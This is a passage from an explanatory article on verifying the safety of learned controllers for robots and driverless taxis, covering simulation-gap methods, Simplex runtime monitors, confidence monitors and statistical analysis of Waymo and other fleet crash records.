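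Nobody can compute the mismatch without real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators instead. At each training step, several randomised copies of the simulator predict what will happen next, and the algorithm adds the variance of their predictions, times a constant, to the cost. The controller learns to avoid situations in which their predictions differ. For a walking robot, these include moments when it is about to stumble.

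As and colleagues tested controllers trained this way on a remote-controlled race car (five trials per controller) and a Unitree Go1 walking robot (ten per controller). SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on both. Plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware. It also did worse at the car's task because it often overshot the target. On the walking robot, SPiDR completed every trial, while another method built for robustness followed commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

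These comparisons are convincing evidence that the penalty helps. The guarantee is weaker because it requires the real system to behave much like the average of the randomised simulators, and it leaves an error term for any mismatch with the real system that the simulators share. If every simulator omits the same sensor delay, their predictions will agree but be wrong, and the penalty will not reflect the error. Developers also have to choose the penalty's constant by experiment, because the right value depends on quantities they cannot know in advance.

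### A guarantee that stops at a better simulator

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* replaces the single number $L$ with a function, so the allowance for error can vary from state to state. In principle, this wastes less of the safety margin. But in the paper's main example, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot, the function was almost constant.

Despite its title, the paper measured the gap between two models of the robot, a textbook equation for its motion and Gazebo, a detailed physics simulator. The guarantee holds for the physical robot only if Gazebo closely matches that robot, so the simulator would still have to be qualified. The paper leaves measurements on real systems to future work.

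Its experiments do show why randomness matters. An earlier version of the method assumed that the same command always produced the same result in Gazebo. With a controller designed that way, the robot collided 44 times in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. With the new gap function, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 repetitions of each command, it never collided in 1,000 runs.

The formal guarantee is narrower than that result suggests. It holds with a probability of 95.95% and covers only the average path. If a robot in a corridor drifts into the left wall in half its runs and into the right wall in the other half, its average path goes straight down the middle, even though every run hits a wall.

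### Testing a new controller on its predecessor's recordings

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) presents Dejavu, a method whose guarantee does not depend on the simulator. It is for teams that already run a safe controller and want to replace it with a better one trained in simulation. The new controller must pass a test before it acts on the real system, and the test uses only data recorded from the existing controller.

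The method relies on both controllers choosing their actions partly at random, with known probabilities. Suppose the incumbent swerves in 10% of runs, the candidate would swerve in 20%, and half of all swerves end in a collision. In 1,000 recorded runs, the incumbent swerves 100 times and collides 50 times. Since the candidate would swerve twice as often, each of those collisions counts double, which gives the candidate's true rate of 100 collisions per 1,000 runs without the candidate having driven.

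In a run with many decisions, the factors multiply. The importance weight at step $t$ is

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities with which the candidate and the incumbent choose action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Multiplying each recorded cost by its weight gives, on average, the candidate's real cost. The world responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it, so those responses cancel out of the ratio, and the calculation needs no model of the world. Noise and delay in the incumbent's sensor readings are already in the recordings. A candidate that takes longer to compute its answer is another matter, because recordings of a faster incumbent cannot show the effect of the extra delay.

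**Stopping at any time.** The team now has to decide when it has enough recordings. If it computed an ordinary 95% bound after each batch and stopped at the first pass, it would pass bad candidates far more than 5% of the time, because every extra look is another chance to be lucky. Dejavu avoids this with a betting game. The team starts with a stake of 1 and bets, run after run, that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. The stake changes according to

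$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big),$$

where $Y_n$ is the weighted cost of run $n$, $m$ is the limit on the same scale, and $\lambda_n$ is the size of the bet, which the team fixes before seeing the run. If the candidate's average cost is really at or above the limit, the bets at best break even on average. A result known as Ville's inequality then puts the chance that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ at no more than $\alpha$. A stake that has grown twentyfold is therefore evidence at the 5% level, whenever the team happens to stop.

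Repeated testing creates a similar problem. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before choosing one. If each check has a 5% risk of error, ten checks could have a combined risk of up to 50%. Their final controllers also did well in 20,000 simulated scenarios, which largely removes the worry in that case, but a company that updates its software every month based on scarce real data doesn't have that extra evidence.

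Dejavu therefore splits one lifetime budget across all tests. The shares are $\tfrac12, \tfrac16, \tfrac1{12}$ and so on, following $1/((k+1)(k+2))$, so their total never exceeds 1. Each share covers every candidate tested against one incumbent. When a candidate passes, the risk allotted to its test carries over to the next incumbent. In the experiments the budget was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the chance that the first controller was unsafe. The guarantee is that, over any number of updates, the chance of ever deploying a controller whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

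A poor simulator cannot invalidate this guarantee, but it can increase the amount of real data needed to obtain it. It tends to produce candidates whose real costs are near or above the limit. Candidates above the limit will almost never pass, and those just below it need a lot of data to pass. When costs vary a lot between runs, halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of recordings needed.

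Tangri and Calliess call the real system the "production environment", but in all three of their experiments it was a second simulator. Two tasks used a physics engine with altered motor strength, mass and damping, and one of these also delayed actions by one step. The third was a small grid with icy tiles. Over 20 repetitions of each task, Dejavu met its guarantee and performed better than the other methods that stayed safe. Those methods included SPiDR, but only after Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty with trial runs in the production environment. A method that learned directly in production performed best but often broke the safety limit.

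Dejavu used a lot of data. In the running task, it took 9.6 million production steps on average, which would be eleven days of continuous operation at ten decisions a second.

It also needs the candidate to resemble the incumbent. If the incumbent never takes an action, no recording can show what that action leads to. Small differences also matter, because a weight that grows by 1% a step reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. Dejavu caps the weight at about 2.7, and its proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap. Some weights did in all three tasks, where the capped weights retained on average 80%, 92% and 98% of what they should have. Capping makes a candidate look safer than it is. If capping had removed 20% of the weight at every step of the running task, Tangri and Calliess's bound on the resulting error would be about 20, while the cost limit was 5. Their results suggest that the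 actual error was much smaller, but the proof did not strictly cover these experiments.

Even a valid bound on average cost does not bound the cost of each run. In the running task, every step above a speed limit has a cost of 1, and a run spent entirely above it has a total cost of about 100 after discounting. A robot that stays under the speed limit in 95% of runs and exceeds it throughout the other 5% has an average cost of about 5, which is the most the task allows. A team concerned about collisions could assign a cost of 1 to a collision and 0 to everything else, so that the average becomes a collision rate. The team would then have to account for discounting, because at 1% per step a collision at step 300 counts only a twentieth as much as one at the start.

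### Random tests in a world that stays the same

The figure of 299 holds only if the tests are independent random draws from the conditions in which the taxi will later operate. Test engineers rarely sample this way, because they book a track and prefer dry days. If rain makes up 10% of the taxi's service and none of its tests, the share of trips that exceed $L$ could be nearly 11% rather than 1%. Runs on a single afternoon are also not independent, because they share the same tyres, light and battery condition.

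A new controller can break the assumption even if the weather stays the same. Akella and colleagues measured the gap at random positions and with random commands, so a situation with an unusually large error, such as cornering at full speed, might make up only 0.5% of their sample. A new controller could spend half its time in that situation. The team can reuse the $L$ from the car park only if it samples the commands that its later controllers will give, which it may not know yet.

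Measuring the gap also requires ground truth, which live data lacks. Akella and colleagues could read their robots' positions directly, and their controllers used the same information, so the gap they measured included no perception error.

Finally, the gap must not change over time. Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics among what Dejavu does not yet handle, and basic conformal prediction, a related way of attaching error bounds to a network's forecasts, has the same difficulty. Tyres wear, cameras get scratched and cities repaint their roads. The old measurements would still be correct for the earlier conditions, but the team would have to run its 299 tests again to restore the confidence level under the new ones.

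## The case for checking safety while the system runs

A team cannot repeat its paired tests every time conditions change, so some engineers conclude that analysis finished before deployment cannot fully guarantee safety. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, point to "unknown unknowns" such as freezing rain, which are hard to predict or simulate and leave too little data for a model. On this view, a small trusted program on the vehicle should provide the guarantee by tracking the vehicle's actual state and overriding the learned controller before an accident becomes unavoidable.

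Learned controllers can fail after small changes to the track or the car's speed. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, Hamilton, Musau and colleagues trained four neural networks to steer a simulated F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. On the training track, none of the four crashed in 30 one-minute runs. When the researchers added traffic cones to the same track, three of the four crashed in every run. One of those three also crashed in every run at 1.5 metres per second instead of the usual 1.

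### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. It combines the learned controller with a monitor, a switching rule and a backup controller. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare it to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

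In every control cycle, the learned controller proposes a command. Before the command reaches the motors, a monitor predicts where it would take the vehicle. If a backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over. Nobody has to analyse the neural network, because the monitor checks only what each command would do.

The switch has to happen while the backup can still reach safety. A taxi doing 50 km/h five metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no brake can save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore separates states that merely break no safety rule from recoverable states. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. If $R$ is the set of these states, the monitor may let command $u$ through in state $x$ only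 if

$$\text{Reach}(x,u,\Delta)\subseteq R.$$

The left-hand side contains every state the system could enter during the next $\Delta$ seconds, where $\Delta$ must be long enough for the backup's first command to take effect. A system that starts in $R$ will then stay there, because either the proposed command keeps it in $R$, or the monitor blocks the command and the backup starts from a state in $R$.

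For the taxi, the backup could be full braking, which needs 12.1 metres to stop it from 50 km/h. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to engage, the taxi travels another 4.2 metres before braking starts. The monitor must switch to the backup while a little over 16 metres of clear road remain. If it switched with only 12.1 metres left, the taxi would hit the pedestrian at about 29 km/h.

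Engineers disagree about which parts they have to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes one school that thoroughly verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching rule before deployment. Another assumes nothing about the backup. Its systems keep computing safe courses of action during operation and can revert to the most recent one at any time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses this second approach, which allows even a neural network to serve as the backup but requires more computation in every cycle.

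### Looking one second ahead on a model car

Musau and colleagues built a Simplex system for the F1/10 that uses a reachability calculation to decide when to switch controllers. The calculation takes only milliseconds because it leaves out the network, whereas Ivanov and colleagues' proofs took more than an hour. It treats the network's latest steering command as fixed and works out only how the car would move.

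The car's control cycle lasts 50 milliseconds, and the check may use 25 of them. The program starts from the car's measured position, heading and speed. It divides the next second into ten steps and, for each step, computes a box that encloses every position the car could occupy. Then it compares the boxes with the track walls and the known obstacles. Because an overlap may be a false alarm, the program halves the length of the steps and tries again with smaller boxes. Each pass takes about twice as long as the last, and the program stops when there isn't enough time for another. If an overlap remains, the backup takes over. The learned controller regains control only after its proposals have passed the check for 25 cycles, or 1.25 seconds.

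Musau and colleagues chose a horizon of one second because the car can stop within that time at the speeds they used. This only approximates the condition for a sound switch to the backup controller. The check shows that the car would hit nothing if it held its current command for a second, but not that the backup could recover afterwards. The backup, which steers towards the widest gap in the lidar scan, has no safety proof either. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the reachability calculation, not the complete architecture.

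In simulation, the car crashed in 93 of 1,440 one-minute runs, or 6.5%. More than half of these crashes happened at 1.5 metres per second with two controllers trained by imitation. A longer horizon eliminated those crashes in later runs.

On the physical car, the check ran on a small onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson TX2. It took 9 to 11 milliseconds on average and missed its deadline in fewer than 0.1% of cycles. These times may make the method look faster than it is, because the program stops a pass as soon as it finds an overlap, and it found overlaps constantly on the physical track. The learned controllers also ran on a separate computer, so the check did not have to share its processor with them.

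The physical car completed all 80 runs without a collision, but the learned controllers drove for only about 9 to 26% of the time, and the backup controller drove the rest. Most of the laboratory track was less than a metre wide. At 1 metre per second, a car that holds its steering angle for a full second travels a metre, so most of the learned controllers' commands appeared to lead into a wall. The results are therefore mainly evidence about the backup controller. The track also had no obstacles, and 80 runs without a collision are compatible with a crash rate of almost 4% per run.

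### Checking whether a proof still applies

A vehicle that cannot repeat an hour-long proof on the road can still check whether the proof's assumptions hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this and tested it on two simulated systems. They first prove the system safe under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on recorded runs. Finally, they combine the estimates into one confidence value.

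One of their systems is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car must reach the top within 110 steps. The proof assumes that the starting position and the sensor errors lie within a certain region, and that the hill is the gentler of two possible hills. To check the first assumption, a monitor keeps many guesses about the start and the errors, and gives more weight to those that fit the incoming measurements. It outputs the share of the weight that lies inside the region. Another monitor tests whether the last six measurements fit the equations for the gentler hill.

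The proof needs both assumptions, so the simplest way to combine their confidence estimates is to multiply them. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give a confidence of 0.72. Averaging would be a mistake because it gives 0.5 when one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly fails, even though the proof no longer applies.

Ruchkin and colleagues compared moments from which a system stays safe with moments from which it does not, and measured how often a monitor gives the safe moment the higher value. Guessing would score 50%. For the mountain car, the individual monitors scored 70% and 67%, and multiplying their values together raised the score to 78%. For an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, the monitors scored 80% and 66%, and the product scored 82%. The monitors were useful partly because broken assumptions usually led to failure. When an assumption failed, the mountain car succeeded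 only 18% of the time, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6%.

The combined value was sometimes too high, exceeding the actual frequency of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points in the worst range of values for both systems. Attempts to make the monitors more cautious worked for the underwater vehicle but hardly helped with the mountain car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a value as an early warning and leaving the final decision to something else.

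Multiplying the probabilities also presumes that the assumptions fail independently. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9 and fail only together, because of a single faulty lidar. Both then hold with probability 0.9, so the product, 0.81, is too cautious. The error is dangerous when safety requires only one of two sensors to work. If each sensor works with probability 0.9 and the same fault disables both, the formula for independent failures gives $1-0.1^2 = 0.99$, but the true probability that at least one works is still 0.9.

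### A teacher that stays with the robot

Real-DRL extends the Simplex idea to a controller that keeps learning on the physical machine. A trigger switches control between the "student", a neural network that learns by trial and error, and the "teacher", a controller calculated from a physical model of the robot.

The trigger uses a boundary set inside the safety limits, which leaves a buffer for delays in computing, communication and the motors. When the robot reaches the boundary, the teacher updates its model from the latest sensor reading. It then computes a control law that, according to the proof, brings the robot back inside the boundary without breaking the limits. The student trains on its own experience and on recordings of these rescues. The closer the robot is to its limits, the larger the share of rescues in the training data.

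The proof assumes that the mismatch between the teacher's model and the real robot stays below a fixed bound. Mao and colleagues do not expect this to hold in all conditions, for instance in a snow squall. A further routine therefore monitors the assumption by estimating the mismatch from live sensor readings, and adds a corrective command when the mismatch grows too large. This routine also depends on the readings being correct.

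Mao and colleagues tested Real-DRL on a real four-legged robot. A rival controller, trained in simulation with randomised friction and delays, broke the safety limits, while Real-DRL stayed within them. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the student walked safely with the teacher switched off. With the teacher available, the robot also withstood kicks, a sudden load of about two kilograms on its back, and a fault that interrupted its control signals. These demonstrations included too few trials to estimate a failure rate.

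On a simulated course with rough ground and ice, the teacher alone finished in 56 seconds and Real-DRL finished in 45. Two earlier designs that combined a learned controller with a model-based backup failed, one by falling and the other by colliding. The teacher was therefore enough for safety on this course, and adding the student made the run 11 seconds faster.

### Faults that reach the monitor too

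A monitor that reads the same sensors as the network can be wrong at the same moment, as in the earlier example of the glass door. The recoverable set may be correct, but the monitor places the car in the wrong part of it.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes that occurred while an automated system was controlling the vehicle and that have public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect an object in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored her. A monitor that took its list of obstacles from the same software would not have intervened in any of the four crashes.

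Their solution is a second obstacle detector that contains no neural network. It groups lidar points by simple geometry and makes no attempt to identify objects, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. An engineer can work out in advance what such a detector will find. In a simplified example that Bansal and colleagues give, it detects every obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ for which

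$$y \ge ax+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the lidar. Suppose $a$ is 0.003 and $b$ is 1 centimetre. The detector will then find anything at least 10 centimetres tall within 30 metres. If the taxi brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it can stop within 30 metres from about 59 km/h. A speed limit of 59 km/h therefore turns a known limitation of the sensor into a restriction on the operational design domain.

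This protects the taxi against errors in the neural network, but any detector that uses only lidar can still miss a glass door. Bansal and colleagues leave combining different sensors to future work. They also assume that data arrives on time and without loss, which may not be true of a live stream. Their tests used recorded sensor data and software-in-the-loop simulation, with deliberately inserted detection faults.

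### Margins for a wrong model

The monitor also needs a model of how the vehicle moves. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) showed how much an error in that model can matter. They built a Simplex system for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They computed the set of recoverable states for each backup controller beforehand, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop. On the robot, the monitor predicted the next state and checked whether it was in the stored set, which took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst.

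To trigger the monitor, the researchers reversed the main controller's turning commands so that the robot steered away from its path. They ran the test first with the equations they had used to compute the recoverable states, then in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, and finally on the robot.

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Largest deviation, original equations | Largest deviation, Gazebo, circular path | Largest deviation, physical robot |
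|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one cycle) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

With the original equations, looking one cycle ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs, as the theory predicts. The physical robot has slipping wheels and motors that take time to respond, and with the same setting it strayed more than 11 metres. In Gazebo, looking half a second ahead appeared to be enough, but on the robot that setting still allowed three violations when the monitor could choose between two backups. Only looking 0.75 seconds ahead kept the robot within its limit in every configuration.

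A conservative margin made the method work, but Jäger and colleagues found that margin by trial, and the original proof does not cover it. They propose including wheel slip and motor delay in the proof. Either way, the team still has to validate a model against the physical robot. This is more manageable than validating a neural network, because a wheeled robot's motion involves only a few quantities and an engineer can measure each of them.

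Larger margins also mean that the learned controller drives less often. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues extended their F1/10 study by letting the parameters of the car's model vary within a range and requiring the check to cover every value. With exact parameters and a perfectly known position, the learned controller drove 80% of the time. With parameters uncertain by 30%, it drove 45% of the time. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors and the uncertainty was 45%, the learned controller drove less than 2% of the time, so the system was safe mainly because it rarely used that controller.

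### The cost of taking over

A switching rule can also hand control back and forth too often. Near the boundary of the recoverable set, small fluctuations in the readings can trigger repeated interventions, which wear out motors and make the motion jerky. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional Simplex design avoids this by never handing control back. Their design does hand it back, and retrains the network after an intervention so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions.

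Other designs set a stricter condition for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. Musau and colleagues require 1.25 seconds of acceptable proposals from the learned controller. Jäger and colleagues wait until the robot is well inside the recoverable set. When they used their system with a neural network that had learned from a human driver, the backup intervened about once per run over three runs, for roughly a second each time, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. Such brief, infrequent interventions disrupt the robot's operation little, but they depend on a learned controller that already performs well.

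A takeover by the backup controller can itself cause an accident when other vehicles are nearby. In their extended study, Musau and colleagues added moving opponents to the simulated track. Simplex cut a camera-based network's collisions from 41 in 60 runs to 12. However, a gap-following controller that had no collisions in ten runs at 0.5 metres per second crashed in all ten under Simplex. The opponents may have run into the car while the backup was driving, because they drove at 0.5 metres per second and the backup never exceeded 0.3 and stopped completely near obstacles.

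A taxi on an empty road can stop safely if something goes wrong. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and an artificial pancreas cannot withdraw insulin it has already delivered. Their backups have to keep flying or keep dosing, and the monitor may have to act long before any reading looks dangerous. Mehmood and colleagues show that this is sometimes possible. Their runtime checks provably prevent collisions among groups of simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

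If another road user swerves directly in front of the taxi, the taxi may enter what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, in which every possible action ends in a crash. Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions in later simulations by looking further ahead, but the backup then drove much more of the time. A team can instead make such states rare by restricting the domain, for example to low speeds or to lanes without oncoming traffic. The monitor cannot enforce that restriction alone because it does not control other drivers.

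## The case for relying on operating experience

Simulators, paired tests and monitors all depend on what engineers thought to include. Engineers choose the weather to simulate, the commands to sample and the sensor faults that a monitor should survive. A taxi fleet on public roads will eventually meet situations they did not anticipate, such as burst water mains, carnival floats and unfamiliar sensor faults. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock call extensive road testing essential for this reason. They contrast a self-driving car with a curtain airbag, which engineers can test properly in a laboratory because they can define and recreate the conditions it will face.

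Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that driverless technologies should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles". A driving record covers the whole service at once, including the network, the computer it runs on, the monitor, the backup controller and any remote staff who help the car when it is stuck. Judging safety this way requires no model of any of these parts, but it does require a great many miles of driving.

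### How many miles without a death

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. The formula for paired tests also applies here, with miles in place of tests. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

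The distance a fleet must drive to show that it causes no more of an event than human drivers do is inversely proportional to how common the event is. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so showing this for injuries takes about a seventieth of the miles it takes for deaths.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed if none occurs | Miles needed to show a rate 20% below the human one |
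|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The third column assumes a perfect record. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The figures in the last column are so much larger because a 20% difference is small, and chance can hide it unless the counts are large. At those mileages, a fleet that really is 20% better would have an 80% chance of proving it. Bigger differences take fewer miles to detect. By an exact version of the same calculation, a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would need about 580 million miles.

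Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing a vehicle. They assumed a fleet of a hundred test cars, which was more than any company was known to have at the time. Fleets have since grown, and companies have logged most of the miles after release, with paying passengers.

### What the largest driverless fleet has recorded

Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human crash rate is exact.

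| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals account only for chance variation. The human figure for injuries is also adjusted upward because, by a national estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

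Empty taxis are another complication, since they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more serious crashes of all US operators and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share rose to 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

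An outside study gives a lower but still large figure. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76% by the same method as above. The result varied widely by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

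Waymo has the longest operating record of any company, but it does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. For deaths, it still relies on simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

### Shadow running

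A team can start collecting live data before it trusts its software to drive. In shadow running, the software receives a working car's sensor stream and computes its outputs, but none of them reach the steering or the brakes. A person or an already approved controller drives the car.

The taxi company could test a new runtime monitor by installing it in cars with human drivers and recording every moment at which it would have braked. If that happens 30 times in 10,000 miles, engineers can check the 30 recordings to see how often the road was clear. They can also look for the opposite error, moments when the driver braked hard and the monitor raised no alarm. Lost lidar rays, late scans and drifting calibration occur as often as they do in service. The monitor also shares the car's computer with everything else that runs on it, unlike the check that Musau and colleagues ran on their model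 car. All this happens often enough to measure within weeks. If the monitor raises ten times as many alarms on the road as it did in simulation, the simulated sensor stream was probably too clean.

Shadow running is an open-loop test, however, so it can't show what the software's own actions would have caused. If a new controller would have braked half a second earlier than the human driver, the recording doesn't show how the car behind would have reacted. This matters because whether a following driver stops in time depends partly on how the car in front brakes, and front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that the automated vehicle was rarely the striking vehicle.

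When an operator takes over from the controller, developers can simulate what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators ready to take over, and includes collisions that occurred only in simulation. The data were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. But the simulation needs a model of how other people would have behaved, which is probably the hardest part of traffic to model, so the team again has to qualify a simulator.

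### Staged release with stopping rules

A controller eventually has to drive on real roads, and in a staged release it starts with a few cars in a small area. The company expands only if the results are good enough. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Kalra and Paddock say pilot studies may be an essential step before widespread use, because some uncertainty will remain however much testing is done first.

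A stopping rule says in advance which results will end or pause the pilot. Without one, a company can explain away each crash as it comes. The betting method that Dejavu uses also works here. Let $h$ be the human rate of injury crashes per million miles, $g$ the lower rate that the company hopes to achieve, $m$ the distance driven in millions of miles and $x$ the number of injury crashes so far. The team tracks

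$$K = e^{(h-g)m}\left(\frac{g}{h}\right)^{x}.$$

$K$ starts at 1. With $h$ set to Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 and $g$ to a fifth of that, a million miles without an injury crash multiply $K$ by about 20, and each injury crash divides it by 5. The company would expand the service if $K$ reached 20 and stop if it fell below 1/20. If crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, a fleet no safer than human drivers has at most a 5% chance of ever qualifying for expansion, however often the team checks, and a fleet five times as safe has at most a 5% chance of being stopped by mistake.

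Two injury crashes in the first few thousand miles would end the pilot. A fleet with Waymo's recorded rate of 0.67 would qualify after about 1.5 million miles on average. A hundred cars could drive that far in less than a month at the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed.

Deaths are too rare for this kind of counting. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 1.6% chance of a fatal accident in 1.5 million miles, so a pilot program of that length without one is almost no evidence about the risk of death, though a fatal accident would be a strong warning. A sensible plan therefore adds rules that don't depend on rates, such as pausing after any death or any crash that the safety analysis had ruled out. A single collision under the conditions covered by a reachability proof shows that at least one of the proof's assumptions was false, even if the fleet's crash rate is low.

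### Monitoring duties under the UN rules

The UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to continuously monitor and report on vehicles in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They also require data storage systems that support oversight throughout a vehicle's life. Vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. UNECE's draft guidance includes a part on monitoring after deployment, to help authorities apply these duties to particular vehicles. If the recorders store enough detail, engineers could also rerun real crashes in the simulator and see whether the simulated car crashes too.

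American experience suggests that the reports should include mileage and record the driver consistently. A standing order from NHTSA requires operators to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its robotaxi competitors don't, so IIHS could count 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not calculate a rate for either. The crash reports are also hard to compare because Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver when a car drives itself, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" in the reports for 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company.

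David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues read every report by hand, which they acknowledge will not work for much larger fleets. Authorities would need mileage data, a common threshold for what counts as a crash, and a clear record of whether a person was supervising to monitor fleets continuously.

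### New software and easy roads

A road record describes the software that produced it, and companies keep changing their software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which gives narrower confidence intervals but could hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo argues that recent miles make up most of the total because its fleet has grown.

A large fleet can also rebuild its evidence quickly for common outcomes, though only after a release is already on the road. Waymo drives millions of miles a week. At four million miles a week, a release in service for six weeks covers 24 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes and Waymo, at its past rate, about 16. A release that doubled Waymo's injury crash rate would very probably stand out. But human drivers would have only about five crashes with serious injuries over the same distance, and Waymo's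 rate is much lower, so a release that doubled it would go unnoticed.

Waymo therefore assesses each software release before deploying it, and uses the crash statistics later to check whether that assessment works, rather than to approve new software. This does test a safety analysis on live data, and so far the results agree with the analysis. But the road record covers only the releases Waymo approved, so it can't show whether the rejected ones were dangerous or whether the process would catch a bad one.

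Waymo's comparison is also limited by where its cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has few miles so far, and its cities have no appreciable snow. Waymo says it also leaves freeways out of the human figures, and weights those figures by how much its cars drive in each part of a city. Adjusting for location matters because, by Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The comparison is therefore reasonably fair for the places where the cars drive, but it says little about how safe they would be on a snowy freeway.

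### Figures that flatter

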